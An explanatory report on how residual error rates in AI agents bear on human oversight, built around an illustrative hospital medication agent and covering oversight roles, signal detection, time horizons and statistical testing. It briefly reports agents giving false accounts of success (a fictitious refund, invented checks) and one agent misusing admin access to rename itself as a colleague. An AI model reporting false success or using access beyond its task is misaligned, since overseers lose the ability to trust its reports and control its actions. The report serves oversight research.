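# How Residual Error Rates in Autonomous Agents Affect Human Oversight and Monitoring

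## What residual error and human monitoring mean

Residual error is the error that remains in an automated system's work after its developers have trained it, tested it and fixed the faults they found. Organisations usually respond with human monitoring, assigning a person to catch the remaining errors. In an illustrative example whose numbers later sections reuse, a software agent at a hospital places 10,000 medication orders a day. One order in 1,000 contains an error that would harm the patient if it went through, an average of ten a day. A pharmacist assigned to watch the agent will spend nearly all her time on orders that need no correction, but her value as a safeguard depends on catching the ten that do.

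### The agent and its errors

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes AI agents as systems that typically use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to carry out many steps without direct human involvement. The amount of human involvement varies. *Defining AI Agents*, a 2026 compendium of criteria and benchmarks, separates autonomy (how far an agent acts without its user) from capability (how well it performs on tests), and most current agents are not fully autonomous. An agent can be high in one and low in the other. For example, a very capable hospital agent has little autonomy if a person must sign every order.

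The *residual error rate* is the share of an agent's actions or tasks that are still wrong after training, testing and fixes. The rate depends on whether it counts actions or tasks, because a task may contain many actions and one bad action can spoil the whole task. It also depends on what counts as wrong. An agent may produce the correct order but skip the allergy check that hospital rules require, and someone has to decide whether that counts as an error before quoting a rate.

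The *catch rate* is the share of an agent's errors that a given check, human or automated, detects in time to stop or repair them. An error that passes every check and takes effect is an *escaped error*. If a pharmacist notices an overdose an hour after a nurse has given it, the error has still escaped, even though the pharmacist detected it.

A *silent error* looks like success and produces no warning, crash or failed test, unlike an impossible dose that a pharmacy system rejects. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, gives the example of an airline agent that told a customer her reservation was updated and a $686 refund processed, when the database had no record of it. Advani calls this false success, in contrast to an honest failure, where the agent admits that it could not finish. Silent errors also occur in systems with many automated checks. Wu (2026), in *When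 Errors Become Narratives*, followed a personal-assistant agent with 4,286 unit tests (small automatic checks of the code) and 827 further governance checks. Those checks raised no alarm in most of the incidents, and people looking at the output eventually caught roughly 70% of the silent failures. This is only one system, but it shows why organisations keep a person monitoring the agent even when automated checks are extensive. In the cases Wu considers most dangerous, the language model had turned an error into fluent, plausible text for the user, which is also hard for a person to catch.

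### Harm, and what an average hides

Most errors cause no harm, and medicine has long recorded errors and harm separately. The index of NCC MERP (2022), the American council on medication-error reporting, ranges from circumstances that could cause an error, through errors without harm, to errors that may have contributed to a death. NCC MERP defines a medication error as a preventable event that "may cause or lead to" inappropriate use or harm, so an order can be an error even if the patient is unharmed.

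The gap between the counts can be large. *Incidence of medication errors in a Moroccan medical intensive care unit* reports 492 errors in 4,942 orders, or ten per 100. It also reports 113 potential adverse drug events, which are errors that could have injured someone, and eight actual ones. Those eight injuries amount to 0.16 per 100 orders, or about one for every sixty errors. The illustrative hospital's figure of one in 1,000 covers only errors that would do harm if nobody stopped them. Its agent's full residual error rate would be higher, perhaps much higher, and the pharmacist would see the harmless errors too.

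Nor does a low error rate say how bad the worst error is. Suppose two agents each get 99.9% of orders right. One makes only small mistakes, such as duplicate vitamin orders; the other now and then orders ten times the intended dose of insulin. Their accuracy is identical. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, make this complaint about standard agent tests, which score a harmless formatting slip and a deleted file as the same failure. They borrow a formula from safety engineering instead:

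$$\text{risk} = P(\text{violation}) \times E[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}]$$

Here a violation is a breach of a constraint placed on the agent, and the second term is the average severity of the breaches that occur.

Multiplying the frequency of violations by their severity gives a better measure than accuracy, but it is still an average. Ten violations of severity 1 and one violation of severity 10 give the same product, though a hospital would not treat them the same way. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that the severity of agent failures is commonly heavy-tailed, with most failures benign and a few catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues therefore leave safety out of their overall reliability score and set a hard constraint that it must not deteriorate. Otherwise, an agent that is safe 99% of the time and catastrophic 1% of the time would get a respectable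 combined score.

They also point out that accuracy does not distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. This difference matters a great deal to a reviewer. If all ten harmful orders concerned children's doses, the pharmacist would know to check those orders most closely.

### Before, during or after

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems to reduce the risks that remain after technical safeguards. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines such oversight as a deliberate activity with two parts, monitoring the system and intervening when necessary. A person provides no protection without both the relevant facts and the ability to act on them. The pharmacist, for example, needs the patient's kidney results as well as the order, and the authority to cancel the order.

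What a human monitor can achieve depends on when she checks the system's output. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) sorts human roles by whether that output could take effect without the person.

- **Approving before the action.** No order leaves the system until the pharmacist signs it. Baum and Laux call this a gate, and it remains one however routine the signature has become.
- **Watching during the action.** Orders go to the ward by default, and she can stop one before the nurse gives the drug. This is a switch: the process runs whether or not she is paying attention.
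- **Inspecting afterwards.** She reads a sample of yesterday's orders. In Baum and Laux's scheme this changes only what the agent does in future, because the orders have already taken effect.

The test is whether a person acts before the effect, regardless of how much time passes. If the hospital held a day's orders until an evening review, the pharmacist would still be acting before the effect. Later inspection can also count towards the catch rate when the effect is reversible. An airline can pay a missing refund the next morning, for example, but nobody can withdraw an injected overdose. People can also set limits in advance, such as a maximum dose, which constrain the agent without anyone reviewing a particular order. Baum and Laux treat such limits as a further kind of control.

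*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) uses "approver" for a user whom the agent consults only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs permission. Passing a case to a person like this is called *escalation*. It protects only against problems that the agent or its rules can recognise, which by definition excludes silent errors. A pharmacist who reviews only escalated orders may never see a bad order that would at least have been in front of her if she had to sign every one.

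Real deployments mix the roles and change them over time. In Utah, Doctronic runs an AI service that renews existing prescriptions. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes a design in which physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before anything goes out and the next 1,000 afterwards. The system then works alone and calls a clinician when its rules require it. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request about three months after launch. Of 2,317 refill requests from January through September 2026, the AI completed fewer than 600.

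In a second Utah pilot, run by the company Legion for psychiatric medicines, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires more than 98% agreement with physicians on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000 before review shrinks to random monthly samples. A disagreement does not necessarily mean harm, but a 99% threshold would still allow almost one disputed renewal in 100, ten times the rate of harmful orders in the illustrative hospital.

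### The decision to object

Whichever role she has, the pharmacist repeatedly decides whether to let an order stand or object to it. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for people looking for faint signals in noise, has names for the possible outcomes. Objecting to a wrong order is a *hit*, and letting it pass is a *miss*. Objecting to a correct order is a *false alarm*, and letting it pass is a *correct rejection*, a confusing name that refers to rejecting the idea that something is wrong. The *base rate* is the share of orders that are wrong before she looks at them, here one in 1,000 if only harmful errors count.

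She rarely has certainty. A dose looks high, but the patient is heavy. Her *threshold* is the amount of evidence at which she decides to object, and it is separate from her skill at telling good orders from bad. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, use the standard terms: sensitivity for how well people detect errors, response bias for their tendency to report one. With *H* as the hit rate (the share of wrong orders she objects to) and *FA* as the false-alarm rate (the share of correct orders she objects to), the usual measures are

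$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(FA)\right]$$

where Φ⁻¹ turns a proportion into a distance along the bell curve, *d′* is sensitivity and *c* is the threshold.

Suppose the pharmacist objects to 80% of wrong orders and 5% of correct ones. Her *d′* is about 2.5 and her *c* about 0.4. If she starts to demand more evidence before objecting, and *c* rises to 1.0 with no change in skill, she will object to only about 60% of wrong orders and about 1.2% of correct ones. She might become this cautious because 5% of nearly 10,000 correct orders is about 500 needless queries a day. A hit rate alone is therefore a poor measure of skill, since someone who objects to every order would score 100%. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models as overseers, refines the measure with the "right-reason hit", in which the overseer rejects a bad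 recommendation and also names what is wrong with it.

Where should the threshold be? *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard answer for a reviewer who wants the best result on average:

$$\beta^* = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{error})} \times \frac{V_{CR} + C_{FA}}{V_{H} + C_{M}}$$

The pharmacist should object when the evidence is more than *β\** times as likely if the order is wrong as if it is right. The second fraction divides the stakes on correct orders (the value of leaving one alone plus the harm of a false alarm) by the stakes on wrong ones (the value of a hit plus the harm of a miss). At one error in 1,000, the first fraction is 999. If the stakes were equal, *β\** would also be 999, and she should object only when the evidence of error is overwhelming. If the stakes on a wrong order are 999 times as great, *β\** falls to 1, and she should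 object whenever the evidence is more likely if the order is wrong than if it is right.

A reviewer who objects less as errors become rarer may be setting a sensible threshold for the consequences she faces rather than being lazy. She deals with the annoyed doctor and the growing queue, while the hospital bears the cost of the injury. A later section takes up the experimental question of how far people's detection falls when errors are rare.

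### Bainbridge's argument

Signal detection theory takes the reviewer's skill as given. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation itself wears that skill away. She wrote about process plants, with examples from the flight deck.

The designer regards the human operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator keeps the tasks that the designer cannot work out how to automate. These come down to monitoring the automatic system and, when it fails, taking over or calling someone who can.

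Taking over requires skills that fade without use. Bainbridge wrote that after a long spell of watching, a formerly experienced operator may now be an inexperienced one, who overshoots and corrects when moving the plant to a new setting instead of getting there smoothly. Knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often and learn properly only by acting and seeing the result. Operators also need a current picture of the process, which takes time to build. Some manual operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant, but a monitor who must step in suddenly has no such picture. Taking over also calls for more skill than ordinary running, because it happens when something unusual has gone wrong.

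Bainbridge thought monitoring was the worse duty, although it looks easier. People cannot effectively watch a display for long when almost nothing happens on it. An automatic alarm can take over the monitoring, but then someone must notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log does not help much either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

The plant installed the computer because it makes decisions better than the operator, yet the operator must check them. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". When the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the operator cannot verify each decision in real time and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. But if human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear why it should determine which ones are acceptable.

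She concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, contrary to the common hope that better automation needs less from people. Operators get practice in their normal work when alarms are frequent, but they have to get it in other ways when alarms are rare. They can take manual control for part of each shift or train on a simulator, though no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen.

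Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument directly to AI agents, whose users must follow long streams of intermediate steps produced faster than they can meaningfully review them. The argument also applies fairly well to the hospital. A pharmacist who stops working out doses herself will slowly lose the sense of what a wrong one looks like, and she will stop sooner if the agent is better. The "impossible task" applies less fully, because checking an order against a published dose limit is much easier than choosing the treatment, and a pharmacist can do it without being as capable as the agent. Bainbridge also granted that people working without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. This favours a pharmacist reviewing yesterday's orders over one with a few seconds to stop today's, although by the time of the later review the patients have already had their drugs.

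## Why autonomous agents keep making some errors

The ten harmful orders in the pharmacist's day could have different causes: a vague instruction, a chance error by the model, a changed database, an unfamiliar drug, or a mistake several steps earlier. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of 95 failed runs of systems in which several language-model agents work as a team. The language model Claude read each log in full and recorded the earliest fault that led to the final failure. In 42% of the runs, that fault was a wrong decision despite adequate information. In 26%, an agent made something up, such as a check it had never performed, and in 11% it misread or dropped something it had already seen. The remaining faults came from tools, task descriptions, the environment or hand-offs between agents.

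These are shares of failures, so they do not show how often agents fail. Wang and colleagues did not have people label the same runs, and they expect that a human check would change some of the categories.

### Open goals, chance and changing tools

Suppose a doctor tells the hospital's agent to "continue home medicines", and the patient's list shows two strengths of the same blood thinner. A human clerk would probably ring the ward. An agent that picks one without asking will sometimes choose the wrong one. More training can only partly fix this, because the request doesn't include the strength the doctor intended.

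Wang and colleagues trace four of their 95 failures to a faulty brief, but their tasks were mostly benchmark questions with one definite answer, so the share in ordinary work is probably higher. METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents did worse on messier tasks. Their scores also dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of running an automatic test. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six current models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

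Chance also causes some errors. A language model normally draws each word at random, weighted by probability, so an agent can handle a request correctly once and get it wrong the next time. But most failures happen on tasks that the agent fails consistently, so running it again will often repeat them. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and varied only on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 26 AI models and 228 tasks. In 83% of cases, a model's repeated runs at a task all succeeded or all failed. If the runs had been independent, with chances of success that depended only on the model and the length of the task, the figure would have been about 60%.

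Tools can also cause errors. If a hospital replaces its 5 mg tablets with 10 mg ones, an agent that still orders two tablets doubles the dose even though its behaviour hasn't changed. Wang and colleagues could hardly observe this kind of error, because their agents worked in sandboxes, and in 92 of the runs no action touched a shared or outside system. They did find tools that reported success after an agent passed them a placeholder, such as a dummy access key, instead of a real value.

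Another fault lay outside the agents. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and in 25 of those the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. A plain text search of the logs found these cases, so the finding does not depend on Claude's labels. Human labellers had earlier blamed 21 of the 25 on an agent other than the coordinator. A residual error rate for the whole system has to include such cases, even though a better model would not prevent them.

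### Rare facts and a lower bound

Agents also perform worse on inputs unlike their training data. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) reports that agents can manage only tasks 40 to 100 times shorter in visual computer use than in software, partly because of poor perception. The hospital's agent could show a similar but smaller gap between common antibiotics and a drug that barely appears in its training data.

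Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove a lower bound for this kind of error. It concerns a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training to be helpful or careful. They give the model an imaginary test. Half the statements are valid ones from the training distribution, and half are errors picked at random from the set *E* of possible errors. The model counts a statement as valid if it assigns it a probability above 1/|*E*|. Let err_iiv ("is it valid") be the share of the test it gets wrong. Then the share of errors in the text it generates satisfies

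$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{iiv} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where *V* is the set of valid statements and δ is a measure of miscalibration, the gap between the probability that the model and the training data place on statements below the threshold.

To prove this, suppose a share *f* of the errors passes as valid. Each of these errors has a probability above the threshold of 1/|*E*|, so the model must generate them at least *f* of the time. Suppose also that a share *g* of the valid half falls below the threshold. A calibrated model then puts about *g* of its probability below the threshold. Valid statements account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of that probability, and errors account for the rest. Before subtracting |*V*|/|*E*|, the two contributions add up to *f* + *g*, which is twice the test's error rate because each half of the test counts for half the score.

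The bound matters most for facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. They assume that the training data contain no errors, that the model is close to calibrated, and that wrong answers far outnumber right ones. For a yes-or-no question, the ratio of right to wrong answers, |*V*|/|*E*|, is about 1, so the inequality gives no useful lower bound on the error rate.

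The theorem also doesn't prove that every deployed model must make errors. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that makes none. It answers a fixed list of questions, does arithmetic with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Later training can teach a model to decline, though they argue that most benchmarks discourage this because a guess might earn a point and "I don't know" earns none. For the hospital's agent, declining means escalating the order to a person. An agent that escalated half its orders might make very few errors, but staff would still have to handle those orders.

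### Early mistakes and long tasks

Wang and colleagues found that faults occur early in a run. In the 88 runs where they could measure position, the median fault came 18% of the way through, and the median gap between the fault and the visible failure was 67% of the run. In one example they discuss, set in a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. The agent, which was logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

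The information needed to stop an error was usually available. In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the log contradicted the mistaken belief before the failure, but agents acted on it in only seven. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs. Agents usually responded by retrying or making a new plan, but this never completely removed the error. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the mistaken belief behind it. Wang and colleagues judge that restoring the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task brief or a stopping rule, so the agent would have repeated it.

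If mistakes stay in the work like this, longer tasks fail more often. With an error rate of ε per step, *n* steps, and no repairs, the chance of finishing correctly is

$$P(\text{success}) = (1-\varepsilon)^n$$

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. It would need to get 99.99% of steps right to complete 99% of such tasks. These figures assume that errors are independent and that any single error makes the task fail. If the agent corrected half its errors in time, its success rate would rise from 37% to about 61%. The rate would also be higher than 37% if the same number of errors were concentrated in a few tasks.

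### From a 50% horizon to a 99% horizon

Step counts are hard to compare across agents, because one agent may do in a single step what takes another ten. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people. It pays skilled professionals to do each task, averages the times of their successful attempts, and has each model attempt the task several times. A model's 50% *time horizon* is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. The agent usually works much faster than the professionals. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November report, gives 27 hours as the highest 50% time horizon.

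A hospital would care far more about the length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to estimate it. He treated failure like radioactive decay, with the same chance of failing in every minute of human task time. This chance is the *hazard rate*. If it is constant, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, and the horizon for any success rate *p* follows from the 50% horizon:

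$$T_p = T_{50} \times \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}$$

The 80% horizon should then be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one seventieth of it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. That ratio is about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough to a third given the noise.

Hamilton (2026) then fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data. This is a standard curve from survival analysis with an extra parameter *k* that lets the hazard rate change:

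$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}, \qquad T_p = T_{50} \times \left(\frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}\right)^{1/k}$$

Here *S*(*t*) is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, and λ sets the time scale. With *k* = 1 the hazard is constant, and with *k* below 1 it falls as tasks get longer. Hamilton estimated *k* to be below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. Ord accepted the correction in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and put the models' typical *k* at about 0.6. For a given 50% horizon, a lower *k* means more success on very long tasks and less on short ones, so high-reliability horizons are shorter.

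The choice of curve makes a large difference for a model with a 27-hour 50% horizon:

| Curve | Estimated 99% horizon |
|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 23 minutes |
| Weibull, *k* = 0.9 | 15 minutes |
| Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | 1.4 minutes |
| Log-logistic, at Ord's ratio of 20 to the 1.4-minute figure | 28 minutes |

METR has used the log-logistic curve for its published horizons. Hamilton found that it fits the data about as well as the Weibull, with seven models favouring each. The two curves nearly agree for success rates between 20% and 80%, where most of the evidence lies, but diverge at 99%, where operators need an estimate. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull on general grounds but calls the 99% horizon deeply uncertain.

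All four figures are also extrapolated from one set of tasks to another. The 27 hours come from new and harder tasks, but Hamilton estimated *k* on METR's older suite and older models. The starting figure is uncertain too, because a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, as the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. Nguyen and Fithian found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, a task's length hardly predicts how hard it is for an AI. Three of the four figures fall in that range, so the differences between them may mean little.

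A falling hazard also does not necessarily mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works. METR's data record whether each attempt succeeded, not when it failed. Ord pointed out in 2025 that a mix of easier and harder tasks would produce the same pattern even if the hazard within each task were constant. The unanimous runs that Nguyen and Fithian counted fit this explanation well. The human estimate has a similar problem because it pools people of different ability. Taken literally, it implies that a person with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have a 99% horizon of about one second.

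METR does not publish a 99% horizon. In its January note, it estimates that measuring one would require about 300 very diverse tasks in each band of task length, and its whole suite had fewer than 300 tasks at the time. The tasks would also need to be almost free of faults. If 2% of them were broken, a perfect agent would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

Short tasks also have a surprisingly large effect on horizon estimates, because models occasionally fail ones that should be very easy. In a March note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) recalculated the results for Claude Opus 4.6 as if it had passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, while its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve became steeper. An alternative curve in the same note, inspired by research on human slips, caps success at 99.5%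 however short the task. If that cap were real, the agent could not match the illustrative hospital's rate of one error in 1,000 even on the shortest tasks.

### Can the rate reach zero?

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that used a small, cheap language model to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and the system made every one correctly. If errors were independent, an agent with 99.9% accuracy per move would have essentially no chance of doing this.

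Their method relies on redundancy. Each call to the model covers one move and receives only the current position, the previous move and the rule to follow. The system discards answers that are too long or badly formatted, which often signal confusion. It then keeps asking until one answer leads by *m* votes. If each vote is independently right with probability *p*, and all wrong votes go to the same alternative, the chance of completing *s* moves correctly is

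$$P(\text{success}) = \left[1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^m\right]^{-s}$$

If 1% of votes are wrong and a move needs a three-vote lead to win, an incorrect move wins about once in a million times, which gives a 34% chance of a perfect game. Requiring a four-vote lead raises that chance to about 99%. Each extra vote in the lead cuts the error rate roughly a hundredfold, so greater reliability requires modest additional voting.

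The puzzle suits this method unusually well. It divides into small steps, its full current state fits in a short prompt, and each position has one right move under the rule, so the system can count matching answers. Meyerson and colleagues also gave the models the rule, so the models only had to carry out a plan. Medication orders are harder to divide into steps, and two good orders for the same patient may differ.

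The assumption that errors are independent is the one most likely to fail on other tasks. If every copy of the model reads the same outdated allergy list, they will all choose the same wrong drug. If the copies shared a misunderstanding on just one step in 10,000, a million-step task would contain about 100 errors that more votes could not remove. In METR's data, 83% of results were unanimous, which suggests that shared failures are common on realistic tasks.

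Formal verification can rule out errors of a specified kind in parts of a complex program. Engineers write a precise specification of what a program must do and then prove mathematically, usually with a computer checking the proof, that the program meets it for every possible input. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes tests of compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, using large numbers of random programs. The researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. CompCert, a compiler with a largely verified core, was the only one in which they could not find a case of wrong output code by early 2011, after about six years of processor time. They had earlier found errors in its unverified parts.

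A formal proof guarantees only that a system meets its specification, provided the proof's assumptions hold. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three verified systems, mostly where verified code met unverified code. In the hospital, engineers could prove that no order above the listed maximum dose ever leaves the system. The proof would not show that the list is correct, that someone entered the patient's weight properly, or that the drug suits the patient. Nobody has a complete specification of the right order for every patient, so engineers cannot prove that an agent always produces it.

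An agent's error rate is unlikely to reach zero in practice on open-ended work, where instructions are incomplete, conditions change and no automatic check can settle every answer. This is a judgement rather than a proven result, and it does not apply to every component or type of error. A hospital that can eliminate tenfold overdoses with a verified limit should do so, even if other errors remain.

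It also does not imply that the error rate has a fixed floor. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months. If that continued and the fitted curves held for short tasks, the error rate on a task of fixed length would fall tenfold in about a year under constant hazard, or in about 20 months under a Weibull curve with *k* = 0.6. Three tenfold falls would reduce the hospital agent's rate of harmful orders from one in 1,000 to one in a million. At 10,000 orders a day, it would still place a harmful order about once every 100 days, and a pharmacist who reviewed every order would read about a million for each harmful one.

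## Estimating a small error rate from tests

A test of 100 orders can hardly distinguish a hospital agent that makes one harmful error in 1,000 orders from one that makes one in a million. Even at the higher rate, the agent would pass without an error about 90% of the time. Estimating a rate this small takes many more cases, and the procedure has five steps:

1. Define what counts as an error, and how severe each kind is.
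2. Draw test cases that resemble the ones the agent will meet in use.
3. Run each case more than once, because the agent's answer can vary.
4. Calculate an upper bound on the error rate, not only the share of errors found.
5. Test again whenever the agent or its surroundings change.

### Definitions, cases and marking

The hospital first has to decide whether breaches of procedure, such as a skipped allergy check, count as errors. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* counts unauthorised actions and privacy breaches as failures, but counts it as a success when an agent notices that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the case to a person. The hospital also needs a separate target error rate for each level of severity, perhaps one duplicate vitamin order in 100 and one tenfold overdose in a million.

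The mix of test cases needs to match the mix in real use. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that software's reliability depends on its environment, so the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. Even a representative sample may contain few of the cases that matter most. If children's orders make up 2% of the total, a random sample of 3,000 orders will contain only about 60. The hospital can sample more children's orders, as long as it weights each group's error rate by that group's share of real orders when it calculates the overall rate.

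Marking schemes for tests contain errors too. When Rabanser and colleagues tested agents on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, they left out 24 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found mistakes in them, such as wrong answer keys.

### The rule of three

Suppose the agent gets *n* test orders right and none wrong. Its error rate could still be above zero, and the question is how far above. If each order independently has the same chance *p* of being wrong, the chance of *n* correct orders in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

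$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} = \frac{2.996}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the *rule of three*. If the true rate were 3/*n* or higher, a clean test would happen at most 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below 3/*n* also depends on what the hospital had reason to believe before the test, so it is not necessarily 95%.

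To show that the agent makes fewer than one harmful error in 1,000 orders, the hospital must check about 3,000 orders and find no harmful errors. To show fewer than one in 10,000, it must check about 30,000. The agent produces that many in three days, but checking them at one minute each would take a pharmacist 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work. METR's estimate that measuring a 99% time horizon takes about 300 tasks in each band of task length fits the same rule, since 3/300 is 1%.

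A test that allows no errors is also hard to pass. An agent whose true rate was exactly one in 10,000 would average three errors in 30,000 orders and have only a 5% chance of making none. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a true rate of about one in 285,000. The hospital should therefore plan for a few errors in the test. The bounds below use the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events.

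| Harmful errors found | 95% upper bound from *n* trials | Trials needed to show a rate below one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/*n* | 105,000 |
| 10 | 17.0/*n* | 170,000 |

The hospital has to fix the number of trials in advance. If it keeps testing after a bad result and stops when the figures look better, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

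These bounds also assume that whoever marks the test notices every error. If the marker notices only a share *c* of them, a test with no detected errors gives a bound of 3/(*cn*). For example, if a pharmacist who catches 60% of wrong orders finds none in 30,000, the upper bound on the error rate is about one in 6,000.

### The limit for very rare failures

The rule works for hours and miles as well as orders. According to Rabanser and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration uses a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. To show by testing alone that it meets this target, a system would have to run for about three billion hours without a catastrophic error.

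The target is more reasonable than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini estimate that a system failing at this rate would have about a 10% chance of causing at least one catastrophic failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems. Their figure implies that the whole fleet would fly about 100 million hours in that time, so it would need around 900 years to fly three billion.

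In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take, on average, to see one failure of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The expected wait is more than a million years when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

They also examined two ways engineers might hope to avoid such long tests. One is to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. But the remaining faults rarely cause failures, so they take a long time to find. For one experimental program, the extrapolation called for removing 23 bugs, and finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years.

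Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote, much as repeated model calls voted on each move in the Towers of Hanoi. Calculating the combined failure rate from each version's own rate requires assuming that the versions fail independently. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions and a million inputs, shared failures were much more common than independence would predict. Testing for independence also takes too long. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in ten million hours. Engineers could run them for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure. If they then assumed independence, they would underestimate the joint failure rate by a factor of 1,000.

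Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem through the software's future. If engineers know nothing about a program except that it has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, they put the chance that it survives another *t* hours at

$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

A system that has run for a thousand hours without failing therefore has only an even chance of running for another thousand without failing. Engineers can claim higher reliability if they start with good evidence from elsewhere, such as a record of success with very similar products. But Littlewood and Strigini argue that this evidence is seldom strong enough to close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

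*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, applies this arithmetic to automated cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars have no higher a death rate, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years. Measuring the rate to within 20%, rather than only bounding it, would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

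*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and two car-industry groups relied on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. With no crashes, the bell-curve formula gives an upper bound of zero on the crash rate. The objection does not affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the exact formula behind the rule of three.

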